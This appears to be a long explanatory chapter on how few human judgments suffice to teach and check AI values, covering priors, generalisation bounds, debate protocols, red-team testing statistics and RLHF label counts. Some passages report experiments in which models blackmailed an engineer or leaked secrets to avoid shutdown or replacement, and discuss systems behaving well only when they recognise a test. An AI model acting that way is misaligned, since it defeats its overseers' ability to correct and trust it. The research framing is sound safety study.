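The teacher's advantage shrinks when several people share the work. One family member might teach a robot where the cutlery goes, and another might correct where it puts the mug. When the first returns, they may waste time teaching the mug's position again. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns giving two comparisons at a time and didn't see what the others had taught.

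| Who chooses the pairs | Comparisons per feature |
|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot has learned | 0.8 |
| Four alternating teachers | 1.1 |
| Four alternating teachers, with corrections from the robot | 0.95 |

In the last case, the robot began each turn by showing the teacher two behaviors and which one it currently rated higher. It chose the pair that would most correct the teacher's estimate of what the robot had learned. This recovered about half of the loss. Giving the teacher a summary of what the robot had learned so far helped with ten features but not with 20 or more.

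### Human teachers

A household that can't write down its weights can't construct the ten near-ties in the proof. It can build pairs around a rough estimate of the weights, but the robot then learns that estimate, including any errors in it. Answering the robot's questions is easier because the household only has to recognize which of two behaviors it prefers. People also don't pick the most informative examples on their own. Mirenzi and Admoni cite an experiment by Cakmak and Lopes in which demonstrations chosen by an algorithm identified the reward far faster than naturally chosen ones.

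Mirenzi and Admoni tested their method with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement. In each block of 16 rounds, they took turns with a simulated partner whose teaching they couldn't see. On their turns, they built one better and one worse arrangement for the robot to learn from.

The robot's final weights were closer to the true ones when it gave targeted corrections than when it gave none, by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. The advantage over simple summaries of the robot's belief was 0.24. With targeted corrections, the participants' own teaching also reduced the robot's expected loss of reward more than it did with no corrections, but not significantly more than with summaries. These effects are small, even though the participants knew the target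 and had a partner who taught perfectly.

The robot chose the pairs itself in two further blocks. Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyze those blocks, so we don't yet know whether the halving they found in simulation also occurs with human teachers.

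## Subtracting what a pretrained model already knows

The minimum of 33 answers for the tidying robot assumes that it starts with no idea what households want. A pretrained language model, which has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, starts with a much better guess. Statisticians call the probabilities that a learner gives to different behaviors before anyone answers a question its prior. If the prior gives the intended behavior a probability of q, people still have to supply about

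log₂(1/q)

bits.

Suppose q is 1/1,000. About ten bits remain, so ten reliable answers are enough if each one halves the remaining probability. With a billion equally likely behaviors, the learner would need 30 answers, so this prior replaces 20 of them. If people answer wrongly 16% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.37 bits, and ten bits take about 27 answers.

The learner needs a few more answers if the questions are random. Suppose each wrong behavior has an even chance of agreeing with people on any one question. After ten reliable answers, the wrong behaviors that still fit have a combined prior probability of about 0.999/2¹⁰, almost the same as the right one's 1/1,000, so the learner is only about half sure. After five more, it is 97% sure.

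Because probabilities add up to 1, a prior that makes some behaviors easier to learn makes others harder. If the prior gives a household's unusual wishes a probability of one in a trillion, the learner needs about 40 answers to identify them. It would have needed 30 if it had treated all billion behaviors as equally likely.

### When the prior favors a near miss

Suppose the household wants the robot to throw away papers that nobody needs, and the prior gives this rule a probability of 1/1,000. A cruder rule, throwing away any paper more than a month old, has a probability of 1/10. So far, the robot has asked only about newspapers and junk mail, and the two rules agree on all of them.

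Each answer fits both rules equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the cruder rule. However many answers the robot gets, it gives the rule the household wants a probability of at most 1%, so it throws away an old birth certificate when it finds one.

One reliable answer about the birth certificate would have eliminated the cruder rule. If people err 16% of the time, each answer about a paper on which the two rules disagree changes the odds by a factor of about 5. The robot favors the intended rule once right answers outnumber wrong ones by three, and is more than 95% sure of it once the margin is five. But someone has to ask about such a paper, and if the rules disagree on only one paper in 10,000, 1,000 random questions have a 90% chance of missing them all.

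Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately created a similar ambiguity. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained language model, on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The reason given was a concern for affordability in one copy's documents and a liking for American culture in the other's. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences.

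The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were identical, so the difference came from what each model had learned beforehand.

### Judgments and description length

Developers can get a guarantee from a prior without assuming that it is accurate. Before they see any answers, they fix a way of writing down rules and assign a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ to each rule that takes L bits to write. With a pretrained model, L is only the number of bits needed to describe how the new behavior differs from what the model already does.

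A rule that disagrees with people on more than a share ε of questions fits n random answers with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). Many rules are in the running, so the developers divide the permitted failure probability δ among them in proportion to the prior. A rule of length L gets a share of δ·2⁻ᴸ. Setting exp(−εn) equal to that share gives

n = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

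If a rule of length L agrees with this many random answers, its error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 990 answers for a 10-bit rule and about 70,000 for a 1,000-bit rule. This is often called an Occam bound, because shorter rules need fewer answers.

The bound applies only to questions drawn the same way as the ones people answered. In the paper example, the cruder rule easily meets a 1% tolerance because it is wrong on only one paper in 10,000. The bound counts a mistake on the birth certificate the same as a mistake on a newspaper.

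Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a version for language models that don't fit every answer perfectly. Suppose a model trains on m prompts with rewards between 0 and 1, and its update (the change to its weights) takes C bits to store. Its expected reward on new prompts is then at least its average reward on the training prompts minus about

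√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

if the researchers sample many responses to each prompt. With 7,500 prompts and a 5% failure probability, the subtraction is about 0.10 for an update of 208 bits and 0.45 for one of 4,358 bits. For three million 16-bit numbers, it is about 47, which guarantees nothing.

The researchers therefore compressed their updates as far as they could. They first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a copy with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it. The compressed updates were on average about 15,000 times smaller and kept 84% to 97% of the performance. The resulting guarantees were within 6% to 11% of the models' measured accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The experiments show that such bounds can be useful for large models, but they don't measure human effort because automatic checks supplied the rewards.

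### Are human values short to point to?

The number of judgments needed to teach a model human values depends on how long a description those values require. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The task's conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to a trained model's weights. A task that is extremely complex by itself can therefore be simple given the model.

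People who think values need a long specification point out that humans care about many things, including safety, company, novelty and fairness, and trade them off differently in different situations. Leaving out one of these could ruin an otherwise good outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account of a person's preferences is much longer than the degenerate ones, which supports this view.

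Optimists can accept all of this and still expect developers to need few human judgments. A model that predicts human writing well has already learned a great deal about what people praise, forbid and regret. Developers then only have to get the model to act on the concept of kindness it has already learned, rather than define kindness themselves, and a short instruction might be enough.

Pessimists reply that the model has also learned many related concepts, such as what people say they want, what raters reward, and how admirable characters behave in novels. If one of these takes seven fewer bits to specify than what people actually want, the prior favors it by 128 to 1, and the two may imply the same answer to nearly every question developers think to ask. Some also expect experience to correct flaws in an agent's abilities but not in its goals. An agent with a false belief about bridges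 discovers the error when its bridge collapses, but skillfully pursuing the wrong goal produces no such signal.

A model can also know a value without acting on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. This gap remained even in the released model Claude Opus 4.5.

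Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to have alien motivations. In a reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that such systems could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. That is a looser target than sharing human values, so it takes fewer bits to specify. But developers may be unable to test some of those inputs in advance, and a near miss there would go unnoticed.

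The number of judgments needed therefore depends less on how long a full description of human values would be than on whether the intended concept is easier to specify than similar concepts and whether people ask questions that distinguish them.

### How small an update can be

LIMA, a 2023 study, is the best-known early evidence that pretrained models need little further training. It turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. The study proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

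A thousand examples can contain far more information than a thousand comparisons, since each example includes a whole written response. A good language model can compress English text to roughly one bit per character, so a thousand 2,000-character responses hold about two million bits, compared with at most a thousand bits for a thousand comparisons. Most of those two million bits concern wording unrelated to the intended behavior, but people still take much longer to write an example than to answer a comparison.

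Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the hypothesis by looking for short programs that adapt pretrained models to a task. A program could contain compressed training examples, a compressed prompt or a small set of new weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6%. Instruction following required longer programs, and the best-scoring ones were slightly more than ten million bits long.

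These lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which the researchers did using large sets of training examples.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller updates. The researchers trained only 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training the same numbers on written solutions raised it only to 83%. The researchers suggest that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to its correctness, which a tiny update has no room for, while a pass-or-fail reward contains only the relevant information.

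However, the training run used 90,000 rewards to find those 208 bits, one for each of four attempts at 7,500 problems over three passes. An automatic check supplied the rewards, but if people had judged every attempt, this very small update would have required 90,000 human judgments.

Format may also explain part of the improvement. With a different setup, the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 adjusted numbers. The gains were clearer on harder tests, where average accuracy over six sets of problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 adjusted numbers and to 55.2% when the whole model was trained. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would leave it unusually little to learn.

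Other work finds that alignment involves more than style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measured how much of an aligned model's performance a pretrained model could match with changes to its output layer alone. Those changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adjusting only the output layer is a poor way to find short programs, so its failure doesn't show that none exist.

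They also agree with critics that a few examples often don't bring a model to its best performance. With a 151-kilobyte program, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K, and much larger programs added little. The last few percentage points may require far more information than the first forty.

All these tests use tasks with checkable scores. They are good evidence that a short update can bring out an ability a model already has. It is harder to test whether an equally short update can make a model behave as intended in situations that nobody scores.

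### Instructions and reasons as feedback

A single sentence can narrow the possibilities more than many comparisons. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combine the two for rewards that are weighted sums, like the tidying robot's. A language model reads a person's instruction and turns it into a prior over the weights w. Comparisons then update the prior through the Bradley–Terry model:

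P(w | answers, instruction) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | instruction).

Suppose the household tells the robot, "Quiet matters most, and be careful with anything fragile," and this narrows the direction of the weights to within 0.5 radian. Only about 0.02% of all directions remain, and the minimum number of reliably answered comparisons falls from 33 to 21. With Bradley–Terry noise, the same instruction reduces the robot's 1,300 comparisons by only about 50.

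If the language model misreads an instruction, later comparisons may not be able to correct the error. In one version of MAPLE, the language model gives a range for each weight, and values outside the range get a probability of zero. If the household's true weight on noise is outside its range, no number of comparisons can raise its probability above zero, because each comparison only multiplies the existing probability. In another version, the probability falls gradually with distance from the language model's guesses, so enough comparisons can correct a bad guess.

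People often leave things out of their instructions, and a model can ask about them. Someone who likes reading about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve, and the model can find out which with one question. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they like, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. In preregistered experiments with 388 participants, the interviews were often more informative than prompts people wrote or examples they labeled, and people found that they took less effort.

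Reasons can also help a model apply what it learned to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across three tests. The researchers then trained it on several kinds of conversations and measured the rate again.

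| Training data | Tokens (word fragments) | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations matched the largest dataset's result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although they resembled the tests much less. They also led to better behavior in a broader automated assessment. Their quality mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution.

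Claude wrote the conversations, so these figures measure the amount of text, not the number of human judgments. Humans mainly contributed the constitution and the design of the data and tests. In an early attempt, the researchers selected good responses with a preference model of the kind used in RLHF. This worked worse than selecting them with a language model given instructions on what to look for, probably because the preference model wasn't well calibrated for such dilemmas.

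In their work on model specs, Li and colleagues found that teaching a model the reasons for a behavior first reduces the number of demonstrations it needs. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then on ordinary conversations consistent with that. In tests where the models could harm people or leak secrets to avoid replacement, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Reaching the same results without the documents took 10 to 60 times as many demonstrations. The documents came to 41 million tokens. One of the models did about as well without them when it was trained on enough demonstrations that included reasoning.

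Explaining the rules also made them harder to misread. When the documents contained only rules, one model misinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and adding the reasons for the rules lowered it to 2%.

### What a small count means

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on its pretraining when later training covers a situation poorly. Most of Claude 4's training in good behavior consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools it had in the dilemmas used to test it. Faced with those dilemmas, it may have continued the story as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on people. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced misconduct, which fits this explanation.

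The problem extends beyond Claude 4. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of a research team at Anthropic, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The successes with advice and explanations show that training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't assume it will.

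If a small number of judgments is enough to teach a model some behavior, the rest of the information came from its prior. The same number may not be enough for a model with different pretraining, or for a behavior that the prior makes unlikely. A few more judgments can often correct an inaccurate prior. If the intended behavior is 1,000 times less probable than developers thought, ten additional reliable answers make up the difference, as long as the questions separate it from the alternatives. But if a similar, more probable behavior fits people's answers to every question asked, the model will learn that behavior instead, and the small number of judgments used won't reveal the error.

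## Checking the result with few judgments

A system that has learned a near miss may give no sign of it, so developers need a way to check the result before they stop asking questions. Checking can take far fewer judgments than learning because it only involves deciding whether one particular possibility is right. Finding the volume cutoff among 1,000 settings means singling out one of 1,001 possibilities, which takes 10 answers, but confirming a proposed cutoff takes only two, one on each side of it.

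The household can check the tidying robot in a similar way. The robot builds the ten near-ties that a teacher would use if its estimate of the weights were correct. If the household prefers the option the estimate predicts in all ten, the household's true weights point within 0.1 radian of the estimate, because no direction farther away fits those answers. Learning the direction in the first place takes at least 33 answers.

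This check is strict, since a robot is certain to pass only if its estimate is within about 0.011 radian. It also depends on reliable answers, since a household whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model would almost never get all ten of these near-ties right.

### A test with two questions

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) studies the opposite arrangement, in which the human knows the right answers and questions the robot. The goal is a short list of questions that works for any robot, like a driving test. A robot passes if, from every starting state, its policy earns within ε of the best possible total under the human's reward.

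They prove that two questions are enough if the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward function of its own. The tester must also be able to build any environment. The test works as follows:

1. The tester rescales the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.
2. The tester builds an environment where the robot has two options in every other state. It can stay there, or it can take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise.
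3. For the first question, the tester sets α slightly below each state's reward and asks for the robot's policy. The robot should stay in every state.
4. For the second question, the tester sets α slightly above each state's reward. The robot should now gamble in every state.

For example, suppose a clean glass is worth 1, a broken one 0 and a dirty one 0.67. With a margin of 0.05, the robot should leave the dirty glass alone when washing succeeds 62% of the time, and wash it when washing succeeds 72% of the time. A robot that does both must value the dirty glass between 0.62 and 0.72 on the same scale.

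The margin depends on how errors add up over time. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, an error of m in each reward changes a policy's total by at most m/(1 − γ). The robot might overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount. To keep the combined loss within ε, the tester uses a margin of ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.05 limits the loss to 1 out of a largest possible total of 10.

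The test always needs two questions, while an earlier method for learning the whole reward function from such questions needs a number that grows with the logarithms of the number of states and of 1/ε. But each question asks for a complete policy, so with 1,000 states the two answers contain 1,996 choices. The tester must also know the reward of every state, which the household's comparisons were meant to reveal.

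The proof also requires a robot that prefers some states to others. A robot that is indifferent to everything counts as rational whatever it does, so it could pass by chance. Brown and colleagues show that without the assumption of rationality, no finite number of observed actions can prove that a policy is exactly right. For example, a robot that chooses wrongly once in every 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of making 100 decisions without a mistake.

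For households that can't state their reward, the researchers build a test from comparisons. They collect the household's answers, remove questions whose answers follow from the others, and ask the robot the rest. In a simulated driving task, a simulated person answered 100 questions, and one test using only 6 of them had perfect accuracy. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate. People still have to answer the original 100 questions, but the same test can check many robots.

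### Random trials

Developers who can't assume that a system is rational can test it on random cases. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is about 5% when p = 3/n, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule, which dates from 1983, to AI safety tests. It takes 299 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1%, 2,995 to bound it at 0.1%, and about 3 million to bound it at one in a million. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set for harmful behavior, the result shows only that its failure rate is below 0.57%.

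The number of trials needed doesn't depend on how complicated the system is. Suppose the tidying robot predicts the household's answers to random pairs whose feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction. An error of 0.1 radian would make it wrong on 3.2% of them, so after 93 correct predictions in a row, we can be 95% confident that the error is smaller than that. For a reward model with 4,096 features, 93 would also be enough, although learning its weights takes at least about 13,600 reliable answers.

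The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that people notice every failure. Prompts in a test often come from a few templates, so a system that handles one prompt is likely to handle its variants. If each template produces ten prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones under Kaur's formula. If people also overlook half of the failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles.

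Testers can need far fewer trials if they search for failures instead of sampling prompts at random. Suppose an expert searching for failures would find one in 90% of dangerous systems and in 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert searches a system once and finds none, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much with random prompts would take about 4,400 trials without a failure, if dangerous systems failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable systems on one in 2,000. To use the expert's result this way, testers have to measure how often such searches find failures in systems already known to be dangerous, and how often they find them in acceptable ones.

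### When to stop testing

If developers fix each failure they find and restart the count until 300 trials in a row are clean, they will eventually get such a run by luck, even if the fixes do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a rule that stays valid when developers look at the results after every trial. The rule bounds the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. It focuses on new kinds because developers can fix or plan for the ones they know about.

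Under the rule, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that this chance is below a threshold, say 1%. At the highest stake, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and each new kind divides it by 100. As long as the chance is really 1% or more, the bets don't favor the gambler, who has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching $20. The developers can stop once the gambler reaches $20. At the highest stake, this takes 302 sessions if no failures appear, almost the same number as a fixed-length test needs. The actual method averages over many stakes and starting times, because new kinds of failure are common early on.

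Once the true chance is clearly below the threshold, the extra wait grows only logarithmically with the time already spent testing. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, no valid rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

In an experiment with records of AI coding sessions and a 10% threshold, the rule needed 3,045 labeled sessions on average. Using cheap automatic labels and auditing a random sample reduced the number of accurate labels to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. A language model also supplied the accurate labels, so the experiment measured how many labels the method saves, but not how well people would provide them.

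### When the situation changes

Like the Occam bound, a random test that finds no failures covers only situations drawn in the same way as the trials. Kaur points out that it places no limit on failures in other situations without an assumption linking them to the ones the test covers.

If no situation becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold. Developers who know this limit holds can keep the same guarantee by running ten times as many trials. Li and colleagues extend their stopping rule to such changes, but developers have to know how much more or less common each task will become.

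The two-question test covers many more changes. The robot can face new layouts, new actions or different consequences and still stay within the tolerance, because a rational robot pursues the same reward everywhere. The guarantee doesn't cover states the tester left out, such as a room full of glassware if the test included no such room.

A robot might also pursue a different reward when it recognizes a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tests can verify a hypothesis about a system only if no other hypothesis predicts the same observations. A system that behaves well only during tests looks the same in them as one that always behaves well, so more trials of the same kind won't expose it.

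### Judging one step of a long argument

People may be unable to judge a long contract or a large computer program as a whole. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

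For example, suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The other debater, Bob, disagrees. Alice has to state how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either at least one of these counts is also wrong or they don't add up to the total. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to count the primes in each half of that range. After 30 rounds, only one number is left. The judge only has to check 30 sums and whether that number is prime.

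Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They describe a computation as a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
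3. The judge reads that number, Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they match.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake at some gate, because correct gates applied to the true input give the right answer. If she made no mistake, any accusation by Bob fails. The gate's number takes log₂ s bits and the gate's output and inputs take three more, so the judge reads

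log₂ s + 3

bits. This is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. When the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, no debate can get by with fewer than log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input.

In the million-gate case, 20 of the 23 bits only identify the single gate that the judge checks. The debaters do nearly all the calculation, and the proof assumes they have unlimited computing power. The proof also requires an exact description of the computation, which developers don't have for most questions about what people want.

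### Arguments that small errors can't overturn

A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that neither side can check. Its solution is to accept only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims.

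*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a simpler protocol. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice reports that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error.

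If Alice reports that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper could overturn the conclusion, and checking a paper at random might find the error only one time in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses.

The sensitivity ρ measures how fragile an argument is. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If he uses the weights that give this sum and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error whenever the conclusion is wrong. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

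Alice then has to defend the subclaim Bob picked by dividing it into further subclaims. After k levels, a person judges the one claim that remains. If Alice's original answer was wrong, a single run exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵏ. The table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of exposing a wrong answer, and how many final claims there would be if every claim had 99 subclaims.

| Levels | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 | All final claims |
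|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 29 | 99 |
| 3 | 23 | 191 | 2,995 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 95 | 3,067 | 299,572 | 9.5 billion |

Each run takes one human judgment, so three levels with a sensitivity of 4 need 191 judgments instead of nearly a million. The savings shrink quickly as arguments become deeper or more fragile.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different questions, any method that fails with probability at most δ needs at least

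(1 − 2δ)ρᵏ

queries about human judgment. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and a 5% failure probability, this is 58. The bound assumes that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask about particular cases.

### Human verdicts and predicted verdicts

The lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker and counts every query either of them makes, including the ones Bob answers by predicting what a person would decide. So it doesn't mean that people have to give ρᵏ verdicts.

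*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the number of human verdicts stays fixed however long the argument is. When a debater needs to know how a person would judge something, it uses its own prediction, which takes only computing time. When the judge needs to know, a real person has to answer. People might judge only a few sentences of a contract of any length. But one debater, Alice, must write out the entire argument in enough detail for people to check, and the other, Bob, must be able to find a flaw if there is one.

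With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, this approach could need only one human verdict, but the debaters would have to work through as many as 970,299 final claims. If Bob predicts people's verdicts poorly, he may also overlook the flaw that the single verdict was supposed to settle. The sensitivity protocol takes 191 verdicts, but Bob doesn't have to predict any of them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that needs no second debater, since developers may not have two equally capable models, one of which is honest. The method works when a conclusion would stay the same even if a share ε of the judgments behind it were wrong. The model must list those judgments and prove that the conclusion follows from them. People then check a random sample of the judgments, and the number of checks needed grows only as 1/ε. For example, if ε is 5%, 59 checks have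 a 95% chance of finding an error whenever there are enough errors to change the conclusion. If one wrong judgment could change the conclusion, people may have to check every judgment.

### Asking the right question

A debate can settle whether a room looks tidy in photographs, but it won't reveal what is under the sofa unless someone asks. Similarly, the two-question test compares the robot only with the reward the tester wrote down, so it can't detect errors in that reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies guarantees that a system will meet unseen requirements drawn from a specified distribution, but these guarantees don't establish whether that distribution captures what people intend.

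Most of the proofs about debate model the human as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their results to answers that vary at random, but not to mistakes that most judges share. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a debater who appeals to a common false belief could keep winning. Low sensitivity protects a conclusion from a few mistaken judgments, but a misconception that affects most of the subclaims could still overturn it.

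## Measuring label savings in experiments

To measure label savings, researchers usually train one system on questions that a selection method chose and another on questions drawn at random. If the first needs 6,000 labels to perform as well as the second does with 9,000, the method saves a third of the labels.

A large saving in labels can come from a small gain in accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new ones by about 1.1%. At that rate, a method that raises accuracy by 1.1% halves the number of labels needed, and one that raises it by about 0.6% saves a third of them.

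The size of a saving also depends on the baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that learning a reward model reduced the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of 1,000, compared with having a person supply the reward for everything the system does. That figure doesn't measure how much choosing the questions saves over asking them at random. When the researchers tested this, asking about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most did worse in some tasks than asking at random.

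### Counts from 2017 to 2025

In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took 3 to 5 seconds to choose the better one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. The study's reward model could take earlier movements into account, which it needed to count rotations. A robot whose reward depended only on the current moment never learned double backflips. The lower count may therefore reflect a better hypothesis class rather than better-chosen comparisons.

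Experiments with language models used many more human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of hours of labelers' time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) counts 92,000 pairs in the same collection. It also gives the sizes of Anthropic's datasets for training a helpful and harmless assistant.

| Year | What people judged | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
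| 2017 | Clips of a simulated robot learning backflips | 900 comparisons |
| 2017 | Clips of Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| 2022 | Responses for training InstructGPT | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses to about 33,000 prompts |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | Over 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| 2023 | Clips of a simulated robot learning double backflips | 300 comparisons |
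| 2025 | Responses in HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons, from more than 121,000 judgments |

Some well-known datasets don't belong in the table because a language model supplied the labels. One is UltraFeedback, whose roughly 60,000 prompts appear in several of the experiments below.

### Whether more labels still help

The table shows how many judgments developers collected, which may be many more than they needed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examined four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Using more of a dataset usually didn't improve results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and sometimes made them worse. About 10,000 examples, or 10% of a dataset, could be enough. However, more data helped reward models predict new comparisons from the same source, and the paper cites earlier work in which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples.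 Extra labels therefore seem to help most on questions like the ones people have already answered.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, late 2024) found that RLHF gains little from more data, but this result doesn't measure the value of more human judgments. The study trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts and used a reward model to score the responses, so the extra prompts added no human judgments. Scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then leveled off, even though the reward kept rising.

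When Hou and colleagues instead gave the reward model more labeled data, it kept improving. In mathematics, with the number of labeled solutions fixed, covering more questions worked better than collecting more solutions per question.

Later work found that adding data to policy training can be harmful. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, under a strategy that selects training prompts in advance, raising the amount of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered overall performance.

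### Selection experiments in 2024

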